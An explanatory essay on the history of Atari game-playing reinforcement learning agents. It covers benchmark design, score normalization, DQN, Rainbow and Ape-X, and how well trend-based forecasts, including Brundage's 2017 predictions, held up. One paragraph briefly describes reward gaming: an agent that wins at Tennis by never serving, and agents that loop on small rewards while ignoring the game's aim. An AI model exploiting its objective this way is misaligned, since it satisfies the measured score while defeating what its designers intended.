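# Were the capability jumps of game-playing reinforcement learning agents predictable in advance?

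## The Atari benchmark and what it means to predict a jump

Game-playing reinforcement learning agents are programs that learn to play games by trial and error, guided by points or wins. In 2013 such programs played a few Atari games, some of them badly. By 2020 a single program design had beaten a human baseline on all 57 games of a standard Atari suite, and other programs had beaten top professionals at Go and StarCraft. Some scores rose sharply within a year, while scores on a few games stayed near zero for most of the period. Over the same years, researchers, forecasters and survey respondents recorded what they expected and when, so we can check how much of this progress anyone predicted. But "Atari performance" can mean several quantities, and a person can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

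### Learning from points

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and rewarding it. The agent observes a situation, picks an action, receives a reward (a number, very often zero) and observes what comes next. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), written for the AI company DeepMind, describes the agent's task as maximizing the reward it collects over time. Many Atari agents, including DeepMind's deep Q-networks, do this by estimating how many future points each available action will bring. After every step, the agent moves its last estimate slightly toward the points it just received plus its estimate for the new situation. Over millions of steps, these updates spread the value of a reward backward from the moment of scoring to the actions that led to it. But an agent starts by acting more or less at random, and if random play never earns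 a point, there is no value to spread backward. Games in which random play almost never scores are called hard-exploration games.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, offered it as a test of general competence, meaning the ability to do well at many different tasks without being tailored to any of them. They wanted games that were varied, interesting and made by someone else, so that no researcher could design a task to suit a favourite method. They thought that competence across the whole range of Atari games was "attainable in a short time-frame yet formidable enough to require new technological breakthroughs". This was already a forecast, but it can't be checked because it gave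 no date or score.

The agent sees roughly what a player would see, in frames 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with up to 128 colours, 60 times a second. It can respond with any of 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions with or without the button. The software reads the score and gives the agent any change in it as the reward. Agents usually hold an action for four or five frames, so they make 12 to 15 decisions per second of play. Nobody tells the agent which shape on the screen it controls or what the game is about. Researchers normally use the same learning program and settings for every game, but train a fresh copy on each. Exhaustive search is impractical. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that looking just one second ahead through every possible sequence of actions would take about 10^75 simulated steps.

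How the games were chosen affects what a high score can mean. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their own methods on five games. For the test, they started with Wikipedia's list of Atari 2600 games, which had 381 entries on 12 July 2012, and kept the 123 that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the software, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They then drew 50 of those at random, bringing the total to 55. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, written for the forecasting research group AI Impacts, could not say where the other two of the now-standard 57 came from, but argued that it hardly matters because most of the suite was chosen at random. Her reasoning seems right as far as it goes, since nothing in the selection favoured games that are easy for machines.

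Later practice weakens the point a little. The original proposal was to tune a method on a few games and then test it, ideally once, on unseen games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers applied this rule inconsistently and sometimes chose their settings on the entire suite. Years of work on the same 57 games will produce methods that suit those games, at least to some extent.

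### The human baseline and the normalized score

Raw scores can't be compared directly across games, since a good score is about 20 in Pong and tens of thousands in Seaquest, so researchers rescale them against a person's scores. In DeepMind's 2015 protocol, as quoted by Grace, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The tester played without sound, because the agents had none, and could not pause, save or reload. The human baseline is the tester's average score over those episodes. This baseline is fairly low. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that the median human world record is about 4,400% of it on the normalized scale. The tester's protocol covered 49 games, and the origin of the remaining human scores is less clear.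 *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) lists the random and human scores that later work uses for all 57 games, and notes that they differ from the tester's original figures.

The human-normalized score sets random play at 0% and the baseline at 100%:

human-normalized score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, random play scores 1.72 points and the human baseline is 30.5, a difference of 28.78. An agent that scores 400 beats random play by 398.28 points, which is about 13.84 times the human margin, or 1,384%.

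The same normalized score can mean different things in different games, because it depends heavily on the gap between random and human play. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, that gap is only 2.15 points, so each additional point adds about 47 percentage points to the normalized score. In Skiing, the human baseline is close to the best possible result, so a perfect run scores only about 108%, and a flawless Skiing agent could score far lower than a merely good Breakout agent.

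### Mean, median and worst game

To follow progress over the years one needs a single number for the whole suite, and the choice of number decides what the progress looks like. Take five invented games and the best agent in each of three successive years, with human-normalized scores in percent:

| | Game A | Game B | Game C | Game D | Game E | Mean | Median | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
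| Year 1 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 300 | 96 | 60 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 0 | 60 | 110 | 160 | 2,000 | 466 | 110 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 120 | 180 | 300 | 20,000 | 4,120 | 180 | 0 |

The mean grows more than fortyfold in two years, almost entirely because of Game E. Without that game, the mean in Year 3 would be 150%. The median, which is the middle score when the games are ranked, rises by 50 points and then by 70. The worst game's score doesn't change. The same results therefore show a huge jump when measured by the mean and no change when measured by the worst game, and both calculations are correct.

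Real agents show the same split. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) compared their agent of the same name with MuZero, another DeepMind program, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game. MuZero had the higher mean score (5,662% against 4,766%) and the higher median (2,382% against 1,933%), but it failed to beat the human baseline on six games, and its fifth-percentile score was 0.03%. Agent57 beat the baseline on all 57 games. MuZero's score of 27,469% on the shooting game Beam Rider alone adds about 480 points to its mean. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also report a capped score, which counts anything above 100% as 100%, so that a very high score on one game can't make up for failure on another.

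The median is the usual summary and the better choice for drawing a trend. But the median of 57 games is the score on the 29th-ranked game, so the 28 games below it could all score zero without changing it. It can also rise while scores on individual games collapse. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports results for a strong agent before and after it was made to replay its most informative past experiences more often. The median rose from 152% to 172%, but the score on Seaquest, a submarine game, fell from 50,254 points to 932, or from about 120% of the human baseline to 2%.

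Scores also depend on the testing rules. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so identical actions always produce an identical game, and an agent can do well by memorizing a sequence of moves. Wang and colleagues' best agent had a median score of 172% when each test game began with a short period of inaction of random length, but 115% when games began from positions in a human expert's games. Time limits can matter even more. In games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, Toromanoff and colleagues point out that a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute limit. If a forecast of "the Atari score" doesn't specify the testing rules, people can therefore dispute afterwards whether it was right, even if it gave a precise number.

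### Four things one might predict

The easiest thing to predict is the level of an average score, such as the median across the suite at the end of next year. Many games feed into it, and their scores tend to rise together. This tendency is so strong that Aitchison and colleagues could estimate the median over all 57 games from just five of them, typically to within about 10%. They were predicting from some games to others for the same agent, not from one year to the next, but their result helps explain why the median rises steadily enough to fit a line to it. The same five games were poor predictors of scores on the hard-exploration games.

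A second kind of forecast gives the date of a threshold, such as the first time a program beats the human baseline on every game. The average is of little help here, because the date depends on the last game in which a program beats the baseline. In the invented example, the forecaster who got the Year 3 median exactly right would still know nothing about when Game A's score will change. Threshold forecasts also need a resolution, a judgment about whether the event has happened as the question was worded. Grace had to make one for a survey question about outperforming professional game testers on "all Atari games", which could mean the 57 games in the standard suite or the more than 500 the console had.

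One can also try to predict which games will remain hard for agents. This depends more on knowing how the games work than on extrapolating trends, and it was possible early on. In 2012 Bellemare and colleagues singled out Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and locked rooms, because it seemed to need planning far beyond any general method they had. Three years later, Wang and colleagues tabulated the scores of five learning agents, and all five had zero points in the game, compared with 4,753 for the human player.

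The strategy an agent will find is the hardest thing to predict, because a score gives so little information about how the agent earned it. In the 2012 tests, the best policy in Tennis was to do nothing, since a player who never serves never loses a point. Machado and colleagues warn of agents that collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a human would consider the aim of the game. A forecaster might predict the Tennis score correctly without foreseeing that the agent wouldn't serve. Forecasts of strategy are also hard to grade, because a strategy that nobody described beforehand has no stated probability.

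### Scoring a forecast and measuring a jump

Where people did state probabilities, the standard measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 90%, 70% and 20%, and the first two happen but the third does not. The gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, their squares are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, and the average is about 0.047. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything gets 0.25. If the 90% event had not happened, its square would have been 0.81 and the average about 0.31, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

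Because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%. The score can't show how good a forecaster is from a single event. If someone gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, they may have been foolish or unlucky, and it takes a run of forecasts to tell which.

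AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as a result far above what the earlier trend would lead one to expect, and measures its size by how many years early the result came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities) gives the example of a 2007 jump in chess worth a bit over five years.

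The size of a discontinuity depends on what the earlier trend is taken to be. Suppose a median score rises from 50% to 100% to 240% in successive years. If the trend was a steady gain of 50 points a year, the last step made 2.8 years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of 1.8 years. If the trend was a yearly doubling, the last step was about 1.26 doublings, a discontinuity of about a quarter of a year. Two earlier data points are too few to tell which trend is right, and even a longer record is not always enough. AI Impacts counted eleven moderate discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it used the usual linear or exponential trends, but none of more than ten years when it fitted a hyperbolic curve to the same data.

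A discontinuity is also not the same as a surprise. It is a gap between a result and a trend line, whereas a Brier score compares a person's stated beliefs with what happened. A laboratory that is about to train an agent on a hundred times more play than anyone before it may fully expect to exceed the public trend. A score can also follow its trend exactly and still surprise people who never plotted it.

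## The first jump, 2012 to 2015

### Scores before deep learning

When Bellemare and colleagues introduced the ALE, they measured how well existing methods could play. Their learning agents were linear. A programmer writes rules that turn each screen into a long list of yes-or-no features, such as "there is some red in this tile", and the agent learns a weight for each feature. It estimates the future points from an action by adding up the weights of the features that are present. They tested five such agents, which differed mainly in their features. Four used features taken from the screen, and the fifth used the console's 1,024 bits of memory. Each agent practised a game for 5,000 episodes of at most five minutes.

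The learning agents played badly. Bellemare and colleagues compared them with policies that learn nothing, such as acting at random or holding down one action for the whole game, and the learners did better in only 40 of 55 games. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, holding down one action scored 21 points and the best learner scored 19.1. In Centipede, holding down one action scored 16,527, almost twice the best learner's 8,804.

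Nobody had yet recorded the human baseline that later became standard, but we can apply it retroactively. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) lists the professional tester's scores for 49 games. If we take the best of the five linear learners on each game, which overstates their performance, their median human-normalized score is about 14%, and they reach 100% on six games. The tester averaged 11,963 in Centipede, so holding down one action beats the human baseline there. These comparisons depend heavily on which human is used. Bellemare and colleagues had used a beginner who had never played Atari games, and the best linear learner outscored the beginner on all five games for which they printed the beginner's score.

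They also tested programs that search instead of learning. The software can save a game and return to it, so a program can try out moves before committing to one. The better of their two search methods, called UCT, ran 500 simulated continuations before each action, looked up to five seconds ahead, and mostly explored the branches that had scored well so far. Measured against the tester's later scores, UCT has a median of about 143% and beats the baseline on 33 of the 49 games. But it took about 15 seconds to choose each action, and each second of play required 12 actions. It also relied on a perfect simulator. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge or Venture, where the rewards were too far ahead for its search to reach.

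### How the deep Q-network learns

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) presented DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN. DQN replaced the hand-written features with a neural network that learns its own features from the screen.

The number it learns to estimate is the Q-value, written Q(s, a): the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Rewards further in the future count for a little less, through a discount factor γ slightly below 1. If the Q-values are right, they have to agree with each other from one step to the next. The value of an action must equal the reward r that it brings at once, plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the situation s′ that follows:

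Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), on average over what may happen next

Training uses the right-hand side as a target. Suppose the network's estimate of the value of moving left in Breakout is 2.0. The agent moves left, a brick breaks for a reward of 1, and the network's estimate for the best next action is 1.5. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, so the first estimate was 0.35 below it. The learning program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to shrink the square of that gap. During training, the agent sometimes acts at random and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.

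The network is convolutional, meaning its first layers are made of small pattern detectors, called filters, that slide across the image. A filter that responds to a ball does so anywhere on the screen, so the network does not have to learn about balls separately for each position. The input is the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and stripped of colour. Using four frames lets the network detect which way things are moving. In the 2013 version, 16 filters process the frames, 32 more process the output of the first 16, and a layer of 256 units combines the results for the whole screen. The network has one output for each available action, so a single pass computes all the Q-values.

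There were good reasons to fear that training would be unstable. Neural networks learn best from varied, independent examples, but successive frames are nearly identical. The agent's own behaviour also affects what it sees next. If it starts to favour moving left, most of its new data will come from the left of the screen, and a mistake can reinforce itself. Mnih and colleagues addressed both problems with a replay memory. The agent stores its last million frames of experience and learns from random batches of 32 stored steps, so each batch mixes many moments of play and the agent can use each experience several times. Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched the replay memory off.

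The 2015 version added a target network, which the algorithm Mnih and colleagues published in 2013 did not have. In the formula above, the same network produces both the estimate and part of the target, so each correction to the estimate also moves the target. To remedy this, the 2015 version computes the targets with a second copy of the network that changes less often.

The last component of DQN is reward clipping, which counts every gain in score during training as +1 and every loss as −1. This lets the same learning settings work for games with very different scoring scales, but it also means the agent can't distinguish large rewards from small ones. The agent was therefore trained to score often, though the researchers evaluated it on its total score.

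### Seven games, then 49

The 2013 tests covered seven games. The network, learning method and settings were the same for all seven, except that in Space Invaders the agent chose an action every three frames instead of every four, because at four it could not see the blinking lasers. The table gives average scores. The contingency learner was another linear agent, which also had features for the parts of the screen it controlled.

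| Game | Random play | Best earlier linear score | Contingency learner | DQN, 2013 | Human | DQN, human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |
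| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |

DQN beat the linear learners on every game and the human on three. Mnih and colleagues overstated its Beam Rider score of 53% when they called it close to human performance. The earlier learners were even weaker than they appear in the table. The scores of 996 in Beam Rider and 271 in Space Invaders match those that Bellemare and colleagues give for policies that hold down one action all or most of the time, and their learners scored lower.

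Besides the linear learners, DQN had competition from HyperNEAT, which evolves a neural network for each game. With the help of a hand-engineered object detector, HyperNEAT had reached 52 in Breakout and 19 in Pong, both above the human's scores. Those scores came from its single best episode, in which it found a fixed sequence of moves that worked, and Mnih and colleagues doubted that such strategies would survive small disturbances. HyperNEAT still beat DQN's best episode in Space Invaders.

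In February 2015 the DeepMind team published results for 49 games in *Nature*. They trained each agent on 200 million frames, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) converts to 38.5 days of continuous play. They reported that DQN reached human level, defined as at least 75% of the tester's normalized score, on 29 of the 49 games. With a threshold of 100%, the count falls to 23. DQN's median normalized score was about 94%, and it beat the best of the five linear learners of 2012 on 43 games.

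DQN's best normalized scores were 2,539% in Video Pinball, 1,707% in Boxing and 1,327% in Breakout, where it learned to tunnel through the side of the wall. The first two scores are high largely because the tester played poorly. In Video Pinball, the tester averaged 17,298 points, barely more than the 16,257 from random play. DQN's lowest scores were 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, 3% in Private Eye, 5% in Gravitar and 6% in Frostbite.

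Part of the progress between the two papers came from a lower human baseline. The human score for Space Invaders fell from 3,690 in 2013 to 1,652 in 2015, and for Beam Rider from 7,456 to 5,775. The 2015 agent gets 122% and 120% on these games, but would have got 51% and 91% against the 2013 human scores. The raw scores still improved a lot, from 1,952 to 10,596 on Q*bert and from 581 to 1,976 on Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues had written in 2013 that Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders were harder because they need strategies that extend over long stretches of time. If that was the obstacle, longer training and a more stable version of the same method went a long way toward overcoming it in two of the three games. Only Seaquest, at 26%, still looked like a game that DQN couldn't play.

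### Did anyone forecast it?

Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast of Atari scores before December 2013. The closest is a remark by Bellemare and colleagues, who gave no date, that competence across the Atari games was attainable in a short time. They also wrote that "much more work remains to be done" and called general Atari play "a challenging but not intractable problem". They proposed moving on to the Commodore 64 and then the Nintendo once Atari became too easy. They were right to expect progress, but nothing they wrote points to neural networks as the method.

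The few opinions about the method were unfavorable. In the 1990s, TD-Gammon had used a small neural network to learn backgammon by playing itself, and became as good as the best human players. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers did less well. According to Mnih and colleagues, this led to a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Theorists then showed that Q-learning with a neural network can diverge, meaning that its estimates can keep growing instead of settling down, and most researchers turned to linear methods because they had better guarantees. We should discount this history slightly because it comes from people who had just overcome the obstacle and had some interest in making it look large, although the linear agents of 2012 are consistent with their account.

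There was also evidence on the other side, all of it public. Q-learning and experience replay were about twenty years old. Deep networks had recently produced breakthroughs in image and speech recognition. Martin Riedmiller, one of the DQN team, had published a method for training Q-networks in 2005, and it had since worked on simple control tasks with camera images. Somebody who knew all this could reasonably have given deep networks a fair chance on Atari. The DeepMind team presumably did, since they tried it, but they left no record of what odds they gave it.

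In late December 2013 the technology news site Slashdot, in *Neural Net Learns Breakout By Watching It On Screen, Then Beats Humans*, wrote that human superiority at hand-eye coordination was "coming to an end". This was a bold forecast given three wins in seven games, and like many forecasts it gave no date. Two years later, Liang and colleagues wrote that DQN had rightly attracted a great deal of attention. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes learning to act directly from pixels as a major achievement. These judgments of the result's importance were made after it was known, so they are not evidence of how likely it looked in 2012.

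### Was it a discontinuity?

The median rose from 14% to 94% in under three years, which looks like a jump. To call it a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, we need to know how fast scores were rising before, but the benchmark was barely a year old when DQN appeared.

The 2012 results give only a rough trend. Three of the five sets of features came from a 2010 thesis by Yavar Naddaf, one of the ALE's creators, and two were new. Taking the best set on each game, the median is 12.5% for the three older sets and 14% for all five, a gain of about three-quarters of a point a year. At this rate DQN's further 80 points would have taken about a century, which is on the border of a large discontinuity. If we assume constant percentage growth instead, they would have taken a little over 30 years, which is a moderate one. Neither estimate is reliable, because the trend has only two points, both from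 the same research group. The best of five sets also can never be lower than the best of three, so some of the gain would appear even if the new features were no better.

The answer also depends on which programs we include. If we include all of them, the best Atari scores did not jump, because the UCT search of 2012 had a higher median score than the DQN of 2015. Leaving UCT out is fair if we care about learning from the screen without a simulator, as most researchers did. But then the jump was only in that way of playing Atari. Someone asked in 2012 when programs would match a games tester on half of the games could truthfully have said that they already did.

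### How close linear learners could come

How sudden the jump was also depends on what the old methods could have done with more effort. Liang and colleagues tested this in 2015 by keeping the linear learner and giving it better features, adding one idea at a time from the structure of DQN's network.

The earlier features recorded where on the screen each colour was. One of the better sets also recorded pairs of colours, but still at fixed positions, so an agent that had learned to dodge a bullet on the left had to learn it again on the right. Liang and colleagues' first change was to record only relative positions, as in "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel". With the same 5,000 episodes of practice, the average result in Pong went from a loss by 19 points to a win by about five. Across the 49 games the median comes to about 39%, nearly three times that of the 2012 learners.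 (They also made the agent act at random less often, which may account for some of the gain.)

They then added features that compare the current screen with the one five frames earlier, so that the agent could detect motion. They also grouped touching pixels of the same colour into "blobs" as a crude form of object detection. The finished set, called Blob-PROST, has about 115 million possible features, most of which never occur in a given game. They trained this agent for 200 million frames, the same number as DQN.

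| Program | Median human-normalized score | Games at 75% or more | Games at 100% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear learners, 2012 (best of five on each game) | 14% | 7 | 6 |
| Linear learner with relative positions, 5,000 episodes | 39% | 18 | 13 |
| Blob-PROST, average of 24 runs | 62% | 22 | 17 |
| DQN, 2015 | 94% | 29 | 23 |
| UCT search with a simulator, 2012 | 143% | 35 | 33 |

The gap between Blob-PROST and DQN is probably smaller than it looks here. DeepMind trained DQN once per game, tested it every four million frames and reported the best version. Liang and colleagues averaged 24 runs and tested each at the end, by which time some had collapsed. Taking its best run on each game, Blob-PROST beats DQN on 32 of the 49 games and reaches the 75% mark on 34, five more than DQN. But the best of 24 runs overstates Blob-PROST's performance, just as the average understates it. Its median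 run beat DQN on 21 games. Liang and colleagues concluded that their agent was competitive with DQN but likely slightly worse overall, which seems about right.

DQN was too slow to run enough times to settle the matter. On an ordinary desktop processor, it made about five decisions a second, so 200 million frames would take nearly four months. Blob-PROST made between 56 and 300 decisions a second.

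The two agents also had different strengths. DQN was far ahead in shooting games such as Star Gunner, where it scored 57,997 points to Blob-PROST's 1,228. Blob-PROST scored ten times as much as DQN in Frostbite, and averaged 778 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN scored zero.

A good part of the apparent leap reflected how undeveloped the old methods were. Few people had worked on features for Atari by 2012, and a single simple idea closed about a third of the gap between the linear learners and DQN. First scores on a new benchmark mostly reflect how little work has gone into it, so a forecaster who had considered effort as well as scores might have expected a steep rise from some method.

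But this is hindsight too. Liang and colleagues knew which ideas to try because they could study DQN's network, and they knew that a much higher score was possible. Their result shows that linear learners could have scored far better in 2013, but nobody had built such learners when DQN appeared, and we can't tell from the result whether anyone would have.

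## Forecasts from the trend line, 2016 and 2017

By 2016 researchers had published enough Atari scores to support a trend line. Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy at Arizona State University, drew one and posted the results online. His forecasts are unusually easy to check because he gave numbers and dates, added probabilities in 2017, and graded them himself a year later.

### The 2016 forecast

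In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best mean and median scores that any single algorithm had reached across the suite. He drew two trend lines for each, one assuming that scores rise by the same number of points every year and the other by the same percentage. He said a serious version would include error bars. In May he wrote that if progress was fairly predictable, the best median would be around 190–250% by the end of the year. He gave no probability, but he specified the "no-op" condition, in which test games begin with a random period of inaction.

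In January 2017 he judged the forecast about right, because two new DeepMind results lay near the bottom and the top of his range. The higher one was probably from UNREAL. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) reported a median of 250% for this agent. UNREAL practises extra tasks alongside the game, such as changing the pixels in each part of the screen as much as possible, so it can still learn when points are rare.

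This match is weaker than it looks. Jaderberg and colleagues tried 50 different settings of the learning program on each game and reported the best few, whereas most researchers use one setting for every game. The 250% also seems to come from a different testing rule. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists UNREAL at 250% when games start from positions in a human expert's play, and at 331% in the no-op condition. If tuning for each game is allowed, the best no-op median of 2016 was well above Brundage's range. Otherwise, it was probably the 172% of Wang and colleagues, which is below the range, and Brundage himself later put it at about 150%. He got the rough pace of progress right, but his forecast is correct only if we mix the two testing rules.

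### The forecasts for 2017

On 4 January 2017 Brundage published new forecasts, this time with probabilities. The latest scores suggested to him that the median was growing exponentially. He gave an 80% chance that the best median at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500%, a range that covered both linear and moderate exponential growth, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%. The mean was 877%, above even his exponential trend line. He gave a 60% chance that it would reach between 1,500% and 4,000% by the end of the year, or 1.7 to 4.6 times its current level.

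He later explained that he had meant agents with one setting for all games. By that standard, his median forecast required a larger improvement than his graph suggested. Reaching a median of 300% from UNREAL's 250% requires an improvement of only a fifth, but reaching it from 150% or 172% requires the score to double or nearly double. If he had allowed tuning for each game, UNREAL's no-op score of 331% would have put the median in the 300–500% range before he made the forecast.

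Two more forecasts concerned Atari, and he gave each a 70% chance. The first was that an agent would score over 120% of the human baseline in Montezuma's Revenge, a hard-exploration game. He thought existing agents were already at about 75%. The second was that some agent would match the final score of A3C, a DeepMind algorithm from 2016, with only 5% as much play. He reasoned that UNREAL learned about ten times faster than A3C and that one more doubling in speed was a conservative guess. But Jaderberg and colleagues' tenfold figure for UNREAL was for Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes and laser-tag games. They reported faster learning on Atari too, without giving a multiple.

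### Rainbow

Most of the progress in median scores up to late 2017 came from fixes to DQN. One of these, double Q-learning, corrects a bias in DQN's training target, which includes the network's highest value estimate for the next action. Suppose three actions are each worth 10, and the network estimates 8, 10 and 12. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses the 12, so it is too high. In double Q-learning, one copy of the network picks the action and a second copy estimates its value. The copies make somewhat different errors, so the second is less likely to overrate the same action.

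With prioritized replay, the agent learns more often from past steps where its estimate was far from the target, rather than drawing all past steps with equal probability. At a typical setting, a step with four times the error is drawn twice as often.

A dueling network separately estimates how good a situation is and how much better or worse each action is than the average action. When the agent learns about a situation by taking one action, its estimates for the other actions improve too.

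Distributional Q-learning predicts the probability of each possible total of future points, instead of only the average. It learns to distinguish an action that brings 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise from one that always brings 5, though both have the same average.

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, October 2017) combined these four ideas with two others. One was multi-step learning, in which the target is the actual rewards from three steps of play plus an estimate of the rewards after that. The other was noisy networks, which explore by adding random noise inside the network instead of occasionally acting at random. Rainbow's median was 223%.

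| Agent | Frames of play per game | Median, no-op starts | Median, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 200 million | 117% | 110% |
| Noisy DQN | 200 million | 118% | 102% |
| Double DQN with prioritized replay | 200 million | 140% | 128% |
| Double DQN with dueling network | 200 million | 151% | 117% |
| Distributional DQN | 200 million | 164% | 125% |
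| Rainbow | 200 million | 223% | 153% |
| UNREAL (tuned for each game) | 250 million | 331% | 250% |
| Ape-X | 22,800 million | 434% | 358% |

(DQN's 79% is lower than the 94% in the previous section because it covers all 57 games instead of 49.)

Hessel and colleagues removed one part at a time to see what each contributed. Prioritized replay and multi-step learning mattered most. The full agent beat the versions without them on 53 of the 57 games. Removing distributional learning made no difference for the first 40 million frames, but the reduced agent then fell behind. Removing the dueling network or double Q-learning barely changed the median, although each helped on some games and hurt on others. Double Q-learning may have had little overestimation left to correct, because Rainbow can't predict totals above 10, which already lowers its estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)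 concludes that the parts fix different problems and are often complementary, but also mentions later work that found different interactions between them on smaller benchmarks.

These results would have made it hard to forecast Rainbow's score from its parts. On their own, double Q-learning raised DQN's median by 38 points, noisy networks by 39 and distributional learning by 85. Prioritized replay and the dueling network added 23 and 34 points to double DQN. A forecaster who added these gains to DQN's 79% would have predicted 298%, which is 75 points too high, even without counting multi-step learning.

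### Ape-X

Both of Brundage's median forecasts came true because Ape-X, the agent that Horgan and colleagues built at DeepMind, reached a median of 434%. Rainbow's results alone would not have met either forecast.

Ape-X separates playing from learning. Rainbow alternates between the two, playing four steps and then training on a batch of 32 remembered steps. In Ape-X, 360 copies of the agent, called actors, play the same game in parallel, each on its own processor core, and send their experience to a shared memory. A single learner trains on steps from it, favouring those with the largest prediction errors. The actors fetch the learner's updated network about every three seconds. Each actor has its own rate of random actions, from 40% down to less than 0.1%, so that some try unusual things while others play carefully enough to get far into the game.

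Each actor plays about 139 frames a second, so together they play about 50,000. In five days of training, they played 22.8 billion frames of each game, 114 times as many as Rainbow. By the conversion Fan uses, that is about 12 years of continuous play, compared with 38.5 days for Rainbow. Yet Rainbow took ten days to train, twice as long as Ape-X. With more actors, the agent gathered play so quickly that it no longer had to reuse each step many times. Rainbow trains on each remembered step about eight times on average. Ape-X's actors produce about 12,500 steps a second and its learner trains on only 9,700, so the learner uses the average step less than once and can skip the routine ones.

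Horgan and colleagues also tested whether more play caused the improvement. They trained Ape-X on six games for 35 hours with between 8 and 256 actors, keeping the learner's number of updates the same. Scores rose consistently with the number of actors. More actors might have helped by keeping the memory fresher, since new steps replace old ones sooner. To test this, they ran 32 actors and stored every step eight times, which made the memory as fresh as it is with 256 actors. The agent did worse than with 256 real actors, so freshness was not enough to explain the gain. Ape-X also differed from Rainbow by training on batches of 512 steps, and Horgan and colleagues found that large batches helped a lot.

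Ape-X, the record-setting agent of 2017, left out distributional learning and noisy networks but kept double Q-learning, prioritized replay, the dueling network and multi-step learning. Researchers had published these four methods before January 2017, but nobody had tried them at the scale Ape-X used.

### How the forecasts scored

In January 2018, Brundage judged each forecast with help from Marc Bellemare, one of the creators of the ALE (*Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, 2018). Brundage had made seven other forecasts that came due, on subjects such as speech recognition and Go.

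| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Brundage's verdict | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median 300–500% | 80% | True (434%) | 0.04 |
| Best median 400–500% | 60% | True (434%) | 0.16 |
| Best mean 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| A3C's score with 5% of the play | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| Over 120% in Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Seven other forecasts | 60–95% | Three true, four false | 1.74 in total |

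His overall Brier score for the twelve forecasts was 0.22, which he described as better than chance, "but barely". His scores varied widely by subject. The four forecasts about average scores and learning speed averaged 0.11, or 0.19 with the Montezuma's Revenge forecast included. The other seven averaged 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time.

One of the seven forecasts should probably not count, because it was about which methods would contribute to a breakthrough in transfer learning (using skills from one task in another), and no such breakthrough happened. Brundage said he was leaving it out, but his published calculation includes it. Without it, his overall score is 0.21 and the other six average 0.23.

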